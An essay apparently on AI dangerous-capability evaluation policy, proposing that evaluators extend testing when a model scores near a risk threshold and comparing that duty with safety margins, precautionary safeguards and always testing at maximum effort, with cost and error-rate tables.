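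*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a collection of recommended practices for AI companies, accepts weak elicitation for models far from a threshold, as long as the company is testing fully by the time a model crosses it. This works only if the company gets a warning in time. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that many evaluations implicitly assume that enough time and computing power separate the first signs of an ability from the dangerous version. The change can be large, as on Irregular's hard hacking tasks, where AISI reports that success rates have risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

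A duty could therefore include a second trigger that applies at any distance from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers may set a performance increase or a period of time that would trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems from the threshold.

### Scarce time and weak testing elsewhere

Evaluators often have little time before a release. Axios reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limits before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

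For many tests, the extra runs are affordable. At AISI's average of about $10 each, 200 long runs cost about $2,000. On a few of Irregular's hardest challenges, where a run can cost nearly $100, 200 runs would cost almost $20,000. New tasks can be much more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that building a harder hacking benchmark responsibly would require buying unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators need to have such tasks ready before testing starts, and may be able to reuse them on later models if the answers don't leak.

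Access and staff time are harder to find, but the developer controls much of both. If the release has to wait for the extension, the developer has a reason to provide them. The Frontier Model Forum says one common kind of assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and that schedules should leave room for surprises. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a capable model could cause harm before its release. Earlier tests would also leave more time for extensions.

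The duty would not apply often. A model with a true success rate of 12% would reach 25 successes in 100 runs less than once in a thousand tests. Even a model exactly at the 20% threshold would score in the zone only about 11% of the time.

A developer could also present "no extension was required" as proof of safety, even if its original test was weak. Every model therefore needs a minimum standard of elicitation, including a check of some failed runs.

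### Where to spend a fixed testing budget

Bova and colleagues offer a way to think about testing near a threshold and testing elsewhere. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test has caught the model. If A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level, the chance of missing the crossing is:

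e^(−A)

Suppose the threshold is at 5 and the model is at 10. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, A is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. Raising the sensitivity below level 6 to 2 then lowers that chance to about 9%.

By the same formula, extra effort near the threshold helps most with models that have only just crossed it. For a model at level 6, raising the sensitivity from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of a miss from 61% to 14%.

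But Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current estimate fall further behind as models improve, and those who watch only a distant threshold may not notice models approaching it. When a model scores close to a threshold, the current estimate is near that threshold, so this advice supports a duty to add effort there. It also suggests including some harder tasks in the extension.

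For models that are approaching a threshold slowly, Bova and colleagues propose preregistering new tests at or near the threshold. Evaluators would write down the results they expect if their current estimate is accurate and those they expect if it is biased, then move resources according to the actual results.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out the sensitivity of real tests. They also assume that tests never produce false positives, so the model can't show when extra testing would cause too many false alarms. Later methods from Arviv and colleagues and from Zhou, Vossler and colleagues control false alarms but don't divide a budget among different levels of danger.

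### Margins, precaution and testing at the cap

A duty to extend has three main alternatives. The evaluator can set the test's threshold lower than the real one, treat every near miss as a crossing, or always use the maximum effort. With a real threshold of 20%, a planned test of 200 runs and a cap of 400, they compare like this:

| Rule | False alarms at a true rate of 15% | False alarms at 18% | Missed crossings at 25% | Missed crossings at 30% | Average runs |
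|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 200 runs | under 1% | under 1% | 60% | 9% | 200 |
| Duty to extend to 400 after 25–28 successes in 100 | under 1% | under 1% | 51% | 6% | 200–270 |
| Safety margin: test against 15% instead of 20% | 2% | 20% | 6% | under 1% | 200 |
| Near misses treated as crossed: 29 or more successes in 200 | 61% | 92% | under 1% | under 1% | 200 |
| Always 400 runs | under 1% | under 1% | 30% | under 1% | 400 |

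These figures cover only chance, and assume that each run uses a different task and the same elicitation.

The safety margin catches far more crossings than the duty without extra runs, but it leads to safeguards on some models that don't need them. If a model is equally likely to have a true rate of 18% or 25%, the margin is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than about twice as bad as a missed crossing. For dangerous abilities, most people would probably consider the missed crossing worse.

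*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a margin partly to allow for weak elicitation, but the margin would need to be very wide to cover the worst cases. Flagging AISI's model at 2 million tokens would mean lowering a 20% threshold to about 5%, which would also flag many models that could never reach 20%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing for later improvements in elicitation by giving each result an expiry date.

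Treating a near miss as if the model had crossed the threshold is quick and rarely overlooks a model that has crossed it. This approach works best when the safeguards impose little burden, or when a firm answer would take longer than the developer wants to wait. Anthropic took it with Claude Opus 4, releasing the model with stronger safeguards before establishing whether it needed them. The approach is a poor choice if the safeguards would keep many useful and harmless models from the public.

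Always testing at the cap is the simplest option, with no zone to game and no interim result to leak. In this example it costs only about $2,000 more per test at AISI's average price, so a special duty to add runs or tokens is hardly worthwhile. But a month of specialist work or a round of fine-tuning for every model could be very expensive. It would be sensible to use the full token budget and number of runs for every model, add a modest safety margin, and apply the duty only to the expensive steps.

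### What a workable duty needs

A duty of this kind has six parts. For a 20% threshold, after a standard test of 400 runs at the full token budget, they could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | a score between 15% and the pass mark, or one on course to reach 20% with the attacker's resources |
| Unit of effort | staff time, fine-tuning compute and runs, each counted separately |
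| Step size | two weeks of work on the agent software, then 200 runs on new held-out tasks |
| Funded cap | two such steps and one round of fine-tuning, with the money set aside before testing |
| Deadline | six weeks after the trigger, with the release on hold until then |
| Default | the safeguards for a crossed threshold apply if the result is still unclear |

The evaluator also has to fix the pass mark for each step in advance.

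The deadline and the default only work together. If an unclear result let the developer release the model with ordinary safeguards, the developer could provide access slowly until the deadline passed. If stronger safeguards are the default, slow access makes the developer more likely to have to apply them.

The cap also affects whether developers will cooperate. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company gives up on research too early when the regulator's standard is too hard to meet. A regulator that commits to a somewhat easier standard in advance gets more research, and both sides benefit. Similarly, a developer facing months of compulsory tests might instead apply the stronger safeguards at once. That would protect the public, but evaluators would learn less about what the model can do.

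A developer that later wants to lift the safeguards would have an incentive to choose an easier test. The evaluator should therefore repeat the strongest elicitation already used, on new tasks, and someone who isn't responsible for the release should score the results.
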